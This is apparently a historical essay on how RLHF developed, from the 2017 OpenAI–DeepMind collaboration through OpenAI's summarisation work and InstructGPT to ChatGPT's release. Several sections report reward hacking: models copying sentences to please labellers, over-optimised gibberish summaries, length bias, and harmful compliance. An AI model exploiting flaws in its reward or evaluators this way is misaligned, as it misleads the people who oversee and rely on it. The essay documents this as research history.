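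Three of the six authors of *Concrete Problems* worked at Google Brain, a research group separate from DeepMind, and the others were at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. The Google affiliation makes the paper easy to credit to DeepMind by mistake. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, named the same four institutions, and OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) credited Google Brain researchers with leading the work. OpenAI mentioned DeepMind only for a different paper, which DeepMind had written with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. DeepMind's connection to *Concrete Problems* was through people who commented on it. *Concrete Problems* thanks one of DeepMind's founders, Shane Legg, for detailed feedback, and a year later he was a co-author of the RLHF paper.

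OpenAI was already promoting joint research with other institutions. It praised the paper as a "cross-institutional collaboration" and invited researchers elsewhere to suggest more papers they could write together.

But personal ties may have mattered more than the institutions. The paper listed Paul Christiano's affiliation as Berkeley, though he had done some of the work at OpenAI, and he joined OpenAI full time in 2017. Amodei moved there from Google within weeks of the paper's release. Karnofsky (2016), writing about the paper on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, said that four of its authors were also friends and technical advisers of the organisation. The cooperation came partly from a small circle of acquaintances who kept changing employers, and they might have worked together without their companies planning it.

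### How the 2017 project began

The fullest account of the project's beginnings comes from Christiano, the paper's first author, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had been writing about the general approach since 2015, and when he started full time at OpenAI in 2017, he thought building a working version would be valuable. He considered using only synthetic feedback, to show that an AI system could learn from a practical amount of it. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using human feedback immediately would be more compelling. The published paper included both kinds of feedback.

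Christiano did not think human feedback would be enough to make powerful AI safe, because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system might do serious damage before anyone could correct it. He wanted researchers to work on these problems. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they had no interest in what might go wrong afterwards. RLHF was meant to show that this kind of training was practical.

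Christiano mentions no competitor in this explanation, which counts against the idea that rivalry prompted the invention. But he was writing six years later, in response to critics who said that RLHF had sped up dangerous AI development, so he had a reason to stress his safety motives. Amodei's comments to Wiblin, made within weeks of the paper's release, are better support. He said that many people at OpenAI doubted that anyone could do useful safety work yet, and that he had been trying to change their minds with *Concrete Problems* and then with the new paper. Some colleagues were persuaded, but others replied that the work was ordinary machine learning and they could not see the link to AGI.

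Amodei and Christiano both describe the project as partly a demonstration for sceptics, and both place much of its origin inside OpenAI. Christiano's history omits DeepMind's part in the 2017 work, which leaves unclear when DeepMind's researchers joined and who invited them. He was describing his own involvement, though, so the omission doesn't show that DeepMind contributed little.

Rivalry may have contributed indirectly by helping to create the laboratory where the project happened. Amodei said he chose OpenAI because it had talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside current AI research. Musk's money and the founders' determination to outbid Google had helped OpenAI recruit those researchers. It is unclear from Christiano's account whether he could have found another employer willing to support the work.

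### Cooperation as one of the aims

Amodei explained the partnership most clearly when Wiblin asked how AI organisations could avoid an arms race and remarked that OpenAI seemed to be collaborating a great deal with DeepMind. Amodei replied that the collaboration was "in part motivated by the idea of the orgs working together". It helped that he had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while. He argued that when people at the major organisations are friends and actively collaborate, there is less fear and uncertainty between them, and they can talk through disagreements. He hoped the same approach would work as more organisations and governments became involved, but did not expect it to be easy.

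This is another reason to doubt that the shared authorship shows the work needed both laboratories. If the researchers wanted to build a relationship between the organisations, they had a reason to write together even if either side could have done the work alone. But Amodei said only "in part", so they may also have needed each other's skills.

He also said that he had been encouraging AI organisations to collaborate in ways they were not already, and that these efforts had caused things to happen that otherwise would not have. He was speaking about organisations in general, and did not say that RLHF would have arrived later or worked less well without DeepMind.

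At the end of the interview, Amodei told listeners who wanted to work on AI safety that DeepMind had "a really great team" and that they should apply there as well as to OpenAI. This was a change from OpenAI's launch nineteen months earlier, when the founders raised salaries to stop DeepMind from hiring their staff.

Jan Leike described the partnership from DeepMind's side in an interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018). He said the laboratories had "just started" collaborating on technical safety and were already doing follow-up work. He hoped to find more joint projects and wanted to see the two organisations "working more closely together". The interview came out in March 2018 but was probably recorded in 2017, because Leike called the first paper recent and Wiblin said he had spoken with Amodei only a few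 months earlier. Leike's remarks are therefore better evidence of early enthusiasm than of the state of the partnership in 2018.

Leike explained the research in technical terms. He thought somebody would eventually have to decide what objective to give an AGI, and he saw the paper as a small step towards learning what people value. He and Christiano were therefore interested in much the same problem, which would have made them natural collaborators regardless of relations between their employers.

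The companies described their collaboration even more warmly in their announcements, though these were also publicity. Leike and colleagues called the work part of an "ongoing collaboration" and cited it, along with DeepMind's role in founding the Partnership on AI, an industry body, as a sign that the company was acting responsibly. OpenAI wrote that the two organisations planned to keep working together on long-term safety, and ended by inviting readers to join its safety team.

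The partnership also helped OpenAI's image elsewhere. Later in 2017, OpenAI researchers cited it in an article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted as *Protecting Against AI's Existential Threat* (2017). The article opened by describing how OpenAI's system had beaten professional Dota 2 players. Axios covered the joint work under the headline *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse* (2017), which credited Musk with cooperating with the company he was very anxious to beat.

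A company would want this sort of coverage whether or not its researchers were sincere, so the announcements are weak evidence of motive. They are better evidence that both intended to keep working together, because the two laboratories later produced a second paper.

### What each side contributed

The size of the teams somewhat supports the cooperation explanation. In July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 staff, and Amodei told Wiblin that the safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due to start in a few weeks. DeepMind's three authors on the paper, Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic, outnumbered OpenAI's safety team. Unless they contributed very little, the project would probably have taken longer without them.

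Their earlier publications were also relevant. Legg had co-written DeepMind's 2015 paper on learning Atari games with deep neural networks. Leike had co-written a 2016 paper about agents that incur a penalty for observing their reward, a problem similar to deciding when to ask for a human judgement. Christiano and colleagues cited it as a guide to how future versions of their method might choose questions better. At OpenAI, Christiano brought the plan for the project, and he and Amodei had already worked through the underlying safety problems together. The two groups had complementary backgrounds, which shows what each could have contributed but not what it did contribute.

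Author order is another clue to who led the work. In machine learning papers, the first author has usually done the most work and the last is often the senior person supervising it. On the 2017 paper, Christiano was first and Amodei last, both from OpenAI, which fits Christiano's recollection of how the project started. On the 2018 follow-up, DeepMind's Borja Ibarz was first and Amodei was again last, so DeepMind seems to have taken over the lead.

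Even the list of contributors may be incomplete. OpenAI credited its announcement to Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray, who was not an author of the paper. The authors also thanked four contractors by name for providing comparisons, but did not say which laboratory had hired them. The papers do not specify who did which part of the work, and neither do the announcements or the interviews with Amodei and Leike. Without those details, nobody can tell whether one laboratory supplied a part of the method that the other could not.

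### How the joint work faded

Neither laboratory announced an end to the partnership, but the 2018 Atari paper appears to be the last one on the method that they wrote together. In November of that year, Leike, Legg, Martic and three others published a research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), with no co-author from OpenAI. They cited the 2017 paper and newer work by Christiano and Amodei, so ideas were still passing between the groups through publications. OpenAI's 2020 paper on training a model to summarise text had nine authors, none of whom had been a DeepMind author on the joint papers.

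The shift to language models may explain much of this. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalled that he wanted to move to language models right after the first paper. A larger OpenAI team began this work in 2018 and had to build a lot of new infrastructure, while colleagues were developing the language model GPT-2. Work that depends on a company's own models and internal tools is harder to share with a competitor than an Atari experiment that runs on public software.

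At the same time, OpenAI's finances were changing in a way that would have given it more reason to protect its research. By March 2018 Altman was planning to let companies invest in return for a capped share of any profits, and a year later OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company that expected to need billions of dollars. OpenAI's stated policy still remained cooperative. The charter it drafted in April 2018 had a section headed "Cooperative Orientation", and the 2019 announcement repeated a promise to merge with an organisation that shared its values, if necessary, to avoid a competitive race.

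The timing is consistent with commercial pressure having ended the joint work, but none of the participants gives that as the reason in their accounts. Rivalry had not prevented the work earlier, when Musk was still on OpenAI's board and its founders were exchanging their most alarmed messages about DeepMind. Researchers also kept moving between the two laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, one of OpenAI's two authors on the 2018 paper, later left for DeepMind, and in 2021 Leike took over the team at OpenAI that Christiano had led.

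## OpenAI's language-model experiments from 2017 to InstructGPT

OpenAI published its paper on InstructGPT, a family of language models trained to follow written instructions, nearly five years after the joint paper on games and robots. In between, OpenAI abandoned one prototype and completed two research projects on text. In both projects, the researchers changed their procedure after problems with the human judgements or the reward model.

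### An abandoned prototype and a larger team

Christiano first tried the method on text in mid-2017, with help from his colleague Alec Radford. They used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older type of language model that reads words one at a time and keeps a compressed memory of the earlier ones. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalled that the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. He gave no results, so it is unclear whether the language model was too weak or something else went wrong. He noted that this was before the release of transformers, the type of network OpenAI used in its later experiments. A transformer can draw directly on any earlier word in a passage, which helps it write longer coherent text.

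Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. He was even more convinced than Christiano that language models were the most important place to test such ideas, and in 2018 he started a larger team to do so. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of that year, but the team did not complete its first project until 2019.

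### The KL-penalised objective

For text, the policy is a pretrained language model, meaning it has already learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. It therefore starts out far more capable than the Atari policies did. Each action is the choice of the next token. The reward model gives a single score to the policy's whole answer to a prompt (the input text).

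RL can easily destroy this fluency, because training will find strange text that the reward model overrates. OpenAI's researchers therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, a technique they took from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The fraction is the probability that the model in training writes this answer, divided by the probability that the starting model writes it. $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The logarithm's average over the answers that the model in training writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

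Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05, and the reward model scores an ordinary summary 2.0 and an odd one 2.5. Training has made the ordinary summary 55 times as likely as before. The natural logarithm of 55 is about 4, so the penalty is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and the final reward is 1.8. Training has made the odd summary 485 million times as likely. The logarithm of that is about 20, so the penalty is 1.0 and the final reward is 1.5. The ordinary summary therefore ends up with the higher reward, despite its lower score. If $\beta$ were 0.02, the final rewards would be 1.92 for the ordinary summary and 2.1 for the odd one.

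A 40-token summary becomes 485 million times as likely if each token becomes only 1.65 times as likely on average, because the per-token increases multiply.

The same formula explains why small errors in the reward model can do so much damage. The policy that would maximize this reward exactly is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

so with $\beta$ at 0.05, an answer that the reward model overrates by only 0.1 ends up about 7.4 times too likely compared with other answers. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum.

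All three OpenAI projects trained their models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The model writes a batch of answers, and a second network, called the value function, estimates how much reward to expect. Training then makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer earned more reward than expected, and less likely if it earned less.

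PPO also limits each update by removing the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set ratio. OpenAI later set this limit at 20% for InstructGPT. If the model had chosen a token with a probability of 10%, pushing it above 12% or below 8% in that update brought no further gain. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this clipping as an approximation that takes less computation than the older algorithm that enforced such a limit. The KL penalty instead restrains how far the model moves over the whole of training.

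### GPT-2 models that copied instead of summarising

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the first results on text. The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the human labellers, but the researchers did not report how many. Each labeller saw four outputs at a time and picked the best, so the reward model used a version of the Bradley–Terry formula with four options instead of two.

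The easier tasks were about style. The model read a short excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens, and labellers chose the happiest continuation or, in a separate run, the most vividly descriptive one. Labellers preferred the model trained on about 5,000 of these choices to the version without RL 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices made almost no difference.

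The team also trained a model to score well on an automatic sentiment classifier built from Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time, which is good evidence that human judgements included something the automatic score did not measure. In these tasks, labellers judged only the style, so the researchers relied heavily on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

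Summarising was harder. The team used posts from the discussion site Reddit, where writers often add their own short summary after the letters "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), and news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They collected 60,000 human choices for each, and continued to collect them as the policy improved. Labellers then compared the trained model's summaries with several alternatives:

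| Alternative | Preferred the trained model, Reddit | Preferred the trained model, news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the post, so it had probably not learned to summarise. Ziegler and colleagues found that it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Its one skill was choosing what to copy. For instance, it skipped greetings and other preambles, but GPT-2 already did this before any training on human choices.

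Copying helped accuracy, since a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source and judged 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate. The supervised model paraphrased more but often swapped names or merged unrelated sentences, and only 8 of its Reddit summaries and 19 of its news summaries were accurate. Labellers were instructed to penalise inaccuracy, and the instructions did not mention copying, so the reward model may have learned the preferences that labellers were told to apply.

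This does not explain why labellers also preferred copied sentences to accurate summaries by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking mainly for copying because it was fast. When picking the best of four outputs, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. As with the robot hand that blocked the camera in 2017, the model had learned from judgements that did not reflect what the researchers wanted.

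Collecting choices during training made careless labelling harder to correct, because some of a labeller's answers had already gone into the reward model by the time the quality checks identified that person. A software fault in data collection, reward modelling or RL also stopped all three.

While reorganising the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards the outputs that people liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced only that, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to halt training,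 like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

### Better summaries, and too much optimisation

Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and its next project focused on the quality of the human data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models in the style of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then collected 64,832 comparisons in which people chose the better of two summaries.

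The researchers stopped updating the reward model continuously. Instead, labellers worked through large batches, and the model was retrained on everything collected so far before the next batch went out. The researchers hired labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, paid them by the hour, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. The total number of labellers is not in the paper, but 21 answered a survey about their backgrounds. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post.

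After this effort, labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. On a sample of comparisons, labellers chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choices between two summaries would agree half the time, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit writers' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries even more often, partly because those summaries were longer and covered more of the post. After a statistical correction for length, labellers still preferred them to the human summaries about 65% of the time, down from about 70%.

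On some datasets, the reference summaries are easy to beat. On news articles, the new labellers still preferred the first three sentences of the article to the published highlights, much as Scale's labellers had in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues examined the 20 of 143 cases where this preference was strongest. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labellers had been reasonable. On Reddit posts, however, copying now scored poorly, whereas the 2019 labellers had chosen the first three sentences over human summaries 97% of the time. The earlier labellers therefore seem to have been wrong about Reddit and at least partly right about news.

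The most important negative result came from training policies against an earlier version of the reward model. The researchers varied the KL penalty to change how strongly each policy was optimised, then asked labellers to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked them less even though the reward model predicted more improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

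The most over-optimised summaries were barely English. One, for a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of unrelated posts used the same odd vocabulary, including "stubbornly postponees", and several ended in a plea for help. The model that wrote them had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, compared with 18 and 14 for the two models in the main results.

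Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Atari games. The 2020 result is stronger evidence about reward models trained on human judgments, because people supplied both the comparisons and the final ratings. The problem also occurs with rewards that aren't learned. When the team selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

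Some of the reward model's biases were visible without any RL. The model generally scored summaries higher after a human editor had improved them, which matched people's preferences. But when the edits made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version about three-quarters of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only about two-thirds of the time. Some of the extra length in the trained models' summaries may therefore have come from an error in the reward model.

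These results took far more labour and computing than the 2017 experiments. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, compared with about five for an Atari run, and the RL stage for the larger model alone took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to spend the same amount on high-quality human summaries for a supervised model to imitate. Their experiment shows that the finished system wrote better summaries than the supervised models, but the missing comparison is a serious gap because some of the gain could have come from spending so much on careful human work, whatever form it took.

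### The three-stage pipeline in InstructGPT

After the summarising work, Christiano thought the method seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's commercial models, and this effort eventually became a separate team led by Ryan Lowe. The results appeared two years later in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might ask.

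OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let outside software send text to the model and receive its reply. GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages, which is different from doing what a user wants. In one example, someone gave it computer code and asked what a list in the code was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice answers, as if continuing an exam paper. InstructGPT tried to answer the question but got some details wrong.

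The team trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the last being the size of the full GPT-3. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, provided the human data. Training had three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Labellers wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, most of which labellers had written themselves.
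2. **Reward modelling.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so labellers produced many comparisons for each prompt they read. A 6-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict the preferred answer in each pair.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The supervised model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the model to raise the score minus the KL penalty. This stage needed no new human judgements.

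The stages can repeat, with labellers ranking answers from the newest model, but most of the comparisons were between answers from the supervised models. OpenAI used the same reward model for all three model sizes, partly because training one with 175 billion parameters was sometimes unstable. Instability remained a common complaint about the method, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proposed a simpler alternative that does not sample from the language model during training.

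People rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so labellers wrote the first ones for training InstructGPT, basing some on what applicants for access had said they wanted to do. OpenAI used these to train an early InstructGPT by imitation alone and released it as a test version in the API in early 2021. Customers who tried it on OpenAI's website saw a notice that their prompts might be used for training, and those prompts became most of the data for the later stages. Nearly half were requests to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement, and only 8% were chat.

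### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

Part of this gap came from how researchers prompted GPT-3. When they put a few examples of good answers before each prompt, GPT-3 behaved more like an assistant, and the preference for InstructGPT fell to 71%. The supervised stage accounted for another part. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against a model of the same size trained only to imitate labellers' answers, which is the best measure of what comparisons and RL added. But as in 2020, the team did not test spending the whole labelling budget on example answers.

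The judges were mostly the same people whose preferences had trained the models, so they might have preferred InstructGPT because it matched their own tastes. To check, the team hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The prompts could also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for its earlier versions, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results.

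InstructGPT was clearly more truthful than GPT-3 in some respects. When asked to work only from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, except that the small model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic language than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no less without that request. It did not improve on measures of social bias.

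*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a paper from outside the InstructGPT project, reported a less favorable comparison. Human evaluators preferred InstructGPT's summaries to human-written ones 35% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-3's. InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 but still worse than human writers at summarization, which was only one of the many tasks its training covered.

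Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT still made mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it hedged, replying that there were too many factors to say. The researchers suspected that they had caused the hedging by telling labellers to reward humility, which taught the reward model to favour hedged answers.

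OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but reversed this order for the final evaluation. As a result, InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when it was harmful. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

RLHF also made the models worse at some tasks. Scores fell on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending to a paragraph), and French-to-English translation. The researchers called this an "alignment tax", meaning the loss of ability that comes with making a model behave as intended.

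Their remedy was to mix the original training into the RL stage. Between rounds of answering prompts, the model also practised predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's training data, and the full objective became

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(x_{\text{pretrain}})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The first term is the reward with its KL penalty, and here $\pi_0$ is the supervised model and $\beta$ is 0.02. The second is higher when the model assigns high probability to the ordinary text. The team set its weight, $\gamma$, at 27.8.

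Without worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model scored 78.1% on HellaSwag, compared with 74.3% after RLHF alone and 80.7% after RLHF with the added text. Labellers liked the answers about as much with the added text as without it. The model trained with the added text still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. A stronger KL penalty also holds the model near its starting point, but in tests on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times larger did not restore the lost scores, and it sharply reduced the reward.

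Training InstructGPT took little computing compared with pretraining GPT-3. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion calculations per second. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.1% as much, and the final RLHF training took 60, about 1.6%. These figures exclude the labellers' work and the trial runs, but Ouyang and colleagues said the total cost including both was still a fraction of GPT-3's.

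### One company's work, published as it went

Researchers at OpenAI did the work for all three papers, so the development of RLHF for language models, unlike the Atari experiments, was not a joint project with DeepMind. Ziegler's team thanked Jan Leike, then still at DeepMind, for comments on the 2019 paper, and by 2022 he had joined OpenAI and was one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team. Cooperation between the two companies can therefore explain where the method started and the involvement of some of the people, but not the engineering that made it work on text.

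Published research contributed to every stage. The KL penalty came from Jaques's group, the Reddit and news data were public, and the joint papers with DeepMind provided the basic design. In 2019 a separate group led by Florian Böhm also used RL to train a summariser, with a reward learned from human ratings of 2,500 summaries. OpenAI's contribution was to do this with much larger models, far more human data and a wider range of tasks.

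OpenAI published its results too, including the failures. In 2019 it released code, a small trained model and some of the human choices, and in 2020 it released the full set of summary comparisons. In 2022 it described the InstructGPT procedure in detail, including the learning rates and the instructions to labellers. But the most valuable ingredient was now a stream of requests from customers, which a competitor could not get from a paper.

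The papers show little sign of rivalry. Ziegler's team gave both safety and better performance as reasons for working on language, and Christiano's recollections are about safety. But research papers seldom mention business motives, so the absence of competitors from these papers is weak evidence. A commercial reason was visible by 2022. Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, and they warned that a method with a high alignment tax might not be adopted. Even a company without competitors would have had reason to act on the argument about cost-effectiveness, because its customers preferred the result.

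## The release of ChatGPT and how much of its success was due to human feedback

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It was the first system trained with RLHF to reach a mass audience, and people often cite its success as evidence that the method matters. But OpenAI changed several other things at about the same time, including who could use the model and how they talked to it.

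### What OpenAI disclosed

In a few short paragraphs, OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT using "the same methods as InstructGPT", with small differences in how it collected the data. For the supervised stage, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT examples, which it had converted into dialogue.

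OpenAI collected comparisons by taking conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picking one of the chatbot's messages at random, generating several alternatives and asking trainers to rank them. As before, it trained a reward model on the rankings and used PPO to fine-tune the chatbot, and it repeated the process several times. The starting model came from the GPT-3.5 series, a successor to GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022.

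The announcement omitted the number of trainers, the amount of data and the size of the model, all of which OpenAI had published for InstructGPT. It also reported no test against a version trained only through the supervised stage, so nobody outside the company could measure what the human comparisons had added.

OpenAI was more open about the chatbot's faults. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, partly because the RL stage had no source of truth to check answers against. It was also too wordy, which OpenAI blamed on over-optimisation and on trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. People used ChatGPT despite this weakness of the method, which was known before the release. Stiennon's team had found a similar bias towards length in their reward model two years earlier.

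The number of people who used ChatGPT surprised OpenAI. Some employees had bet on how many would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted in Willison's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it had reached a million users within five days. After two months it had more than 30 million, according to two people who spoke to Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*. Picciano's *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (2023) reprinted Roose's column in full. A figure of 100 million also circulated, but Willison considered it less reliable because it came from SimilarWeb, which estimates traffic from data gathered by browser extensions.

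### Whether a competitor set the date

Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded after leaving OpenAI in late 2020, already had a similar assistant when ChatGPT came out. The company wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of its assistant, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

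Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) linked ChatGPT's release directly to Anthropic's work on a chatbot. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI heard about that work in late 2022 and that Sam Altman immediately ordered staff to fast-track a competing chatbot. The article suggested that the generative AI boom might have come later without the rivalry between the two companies.

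A longer version of the same report, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), adds that some OpenAI employees were already building a "super-assistant", while co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. Officials considered launching the assistant in March 2023 with the more powerful model GPT-4. Rumours about Anthropic reached Altman in mid-November, and one source recalled suddenly being told to ship a chatbot in two weeks.

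Roose had published much the same story in February 2023, less than three months after the events. His sources also described a surprise order in mid-November, a two-week deadline and an earlier plan to launch chatbots alongside GPT-4. Roose wrote that some executives feared being upstaged by "rival companies", but he did not name Anthropic among them. He also reported a second motive, which was to get feedback on an older model that would help OpenAI improve the new one.

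Little of this history is documented. OpenAI's announcement gives the release date and shows that the underlying model had existed for months. Anthropic's statement about Claude is also on the record, but the company made it after ChatGPT's success, in an essay about its own caution. Everything about the order itself comes from anonymous sources' recollections, and neither report cites an email or memo recording it. The two reports agree on the deadline and the change of plan, so those parts are fairly well supported, although some of the same people may have spoken to both. The claim that Anthropic in particular prompted the order is weaker because it appeared more than three years later, when OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to sell shares to the public and people had more reason to remember the launch as a contest between them.

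If the sources are right, fear of a competitor brought the release forward by about three or four months. That supports the rivalry explanation for the product's timing, but it is little evidence about the training method, since OpenAI already had the InstructGPT procedure and, according to Roose, an unreleased chatbot that staff could update. OpenAI may also have hurried to beat a launch that Anthropic had not planned. Anthropic wrote that it began deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed, and ChatGPT had done much to narrow it.

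### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

The best way to isolate the effect of RLHF would be to compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained with it. OpenAI sold developers access to two models that came close to this. Text-davinci-002 had been available since about March 2022, and text-davinci-003 came out days before ChatGPT.

Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers that people had written and on model answers that a human labeller had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and PPO, so it is the only one of the two that used RLHF.

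Both models therefore learned from human judgements, and the comparison tests only how OpenAI used them. The filter kept only answers rated 7 out of 7, so if a labeller gave two answers full marks, the model would learn to imitate both equally, even if one was slightly better. A reward model might score the better answer 3 and the other 2, and PPO would keep making the better one more likely. PPO also directly makes poor answers less likely, whereas the filter only leaves them out of the training data. In the discussion under Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant argued that a model trained on a filtered pool may never learn to do better than a typical answer in the pool. Others disagreed over whether repeated filtering counts as a kind of reinforcement learning.

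Reports of how the two models differed in practice were mostly informal. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested "real but modest effects". Someone who used OpenAI's models most days noticed a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, but a much less clear one from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. Another participant had been unimpressed by conversations with text-davinci-002 and thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out.

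The companies' own descriptions were more favourable. OpenAI said that text-davinci-003 could write longer texts and so handle tasks that had not been feasible before, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*. Longer text is not clearly an improvement, though, because labellers and reward models both tend to overrate length. Scale described the new model as better aligned with people's instructions, but Scale supplies human data for this kind of training and so had an interest in the method looking good.

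Even a careful test of the two models could not have isolated the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed other things between them. The company warned that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so even two models trained the same way could differ in their data. If text-davinci-003 had better example answers to imitate before the RL stage, some of its advantage came from those answers.

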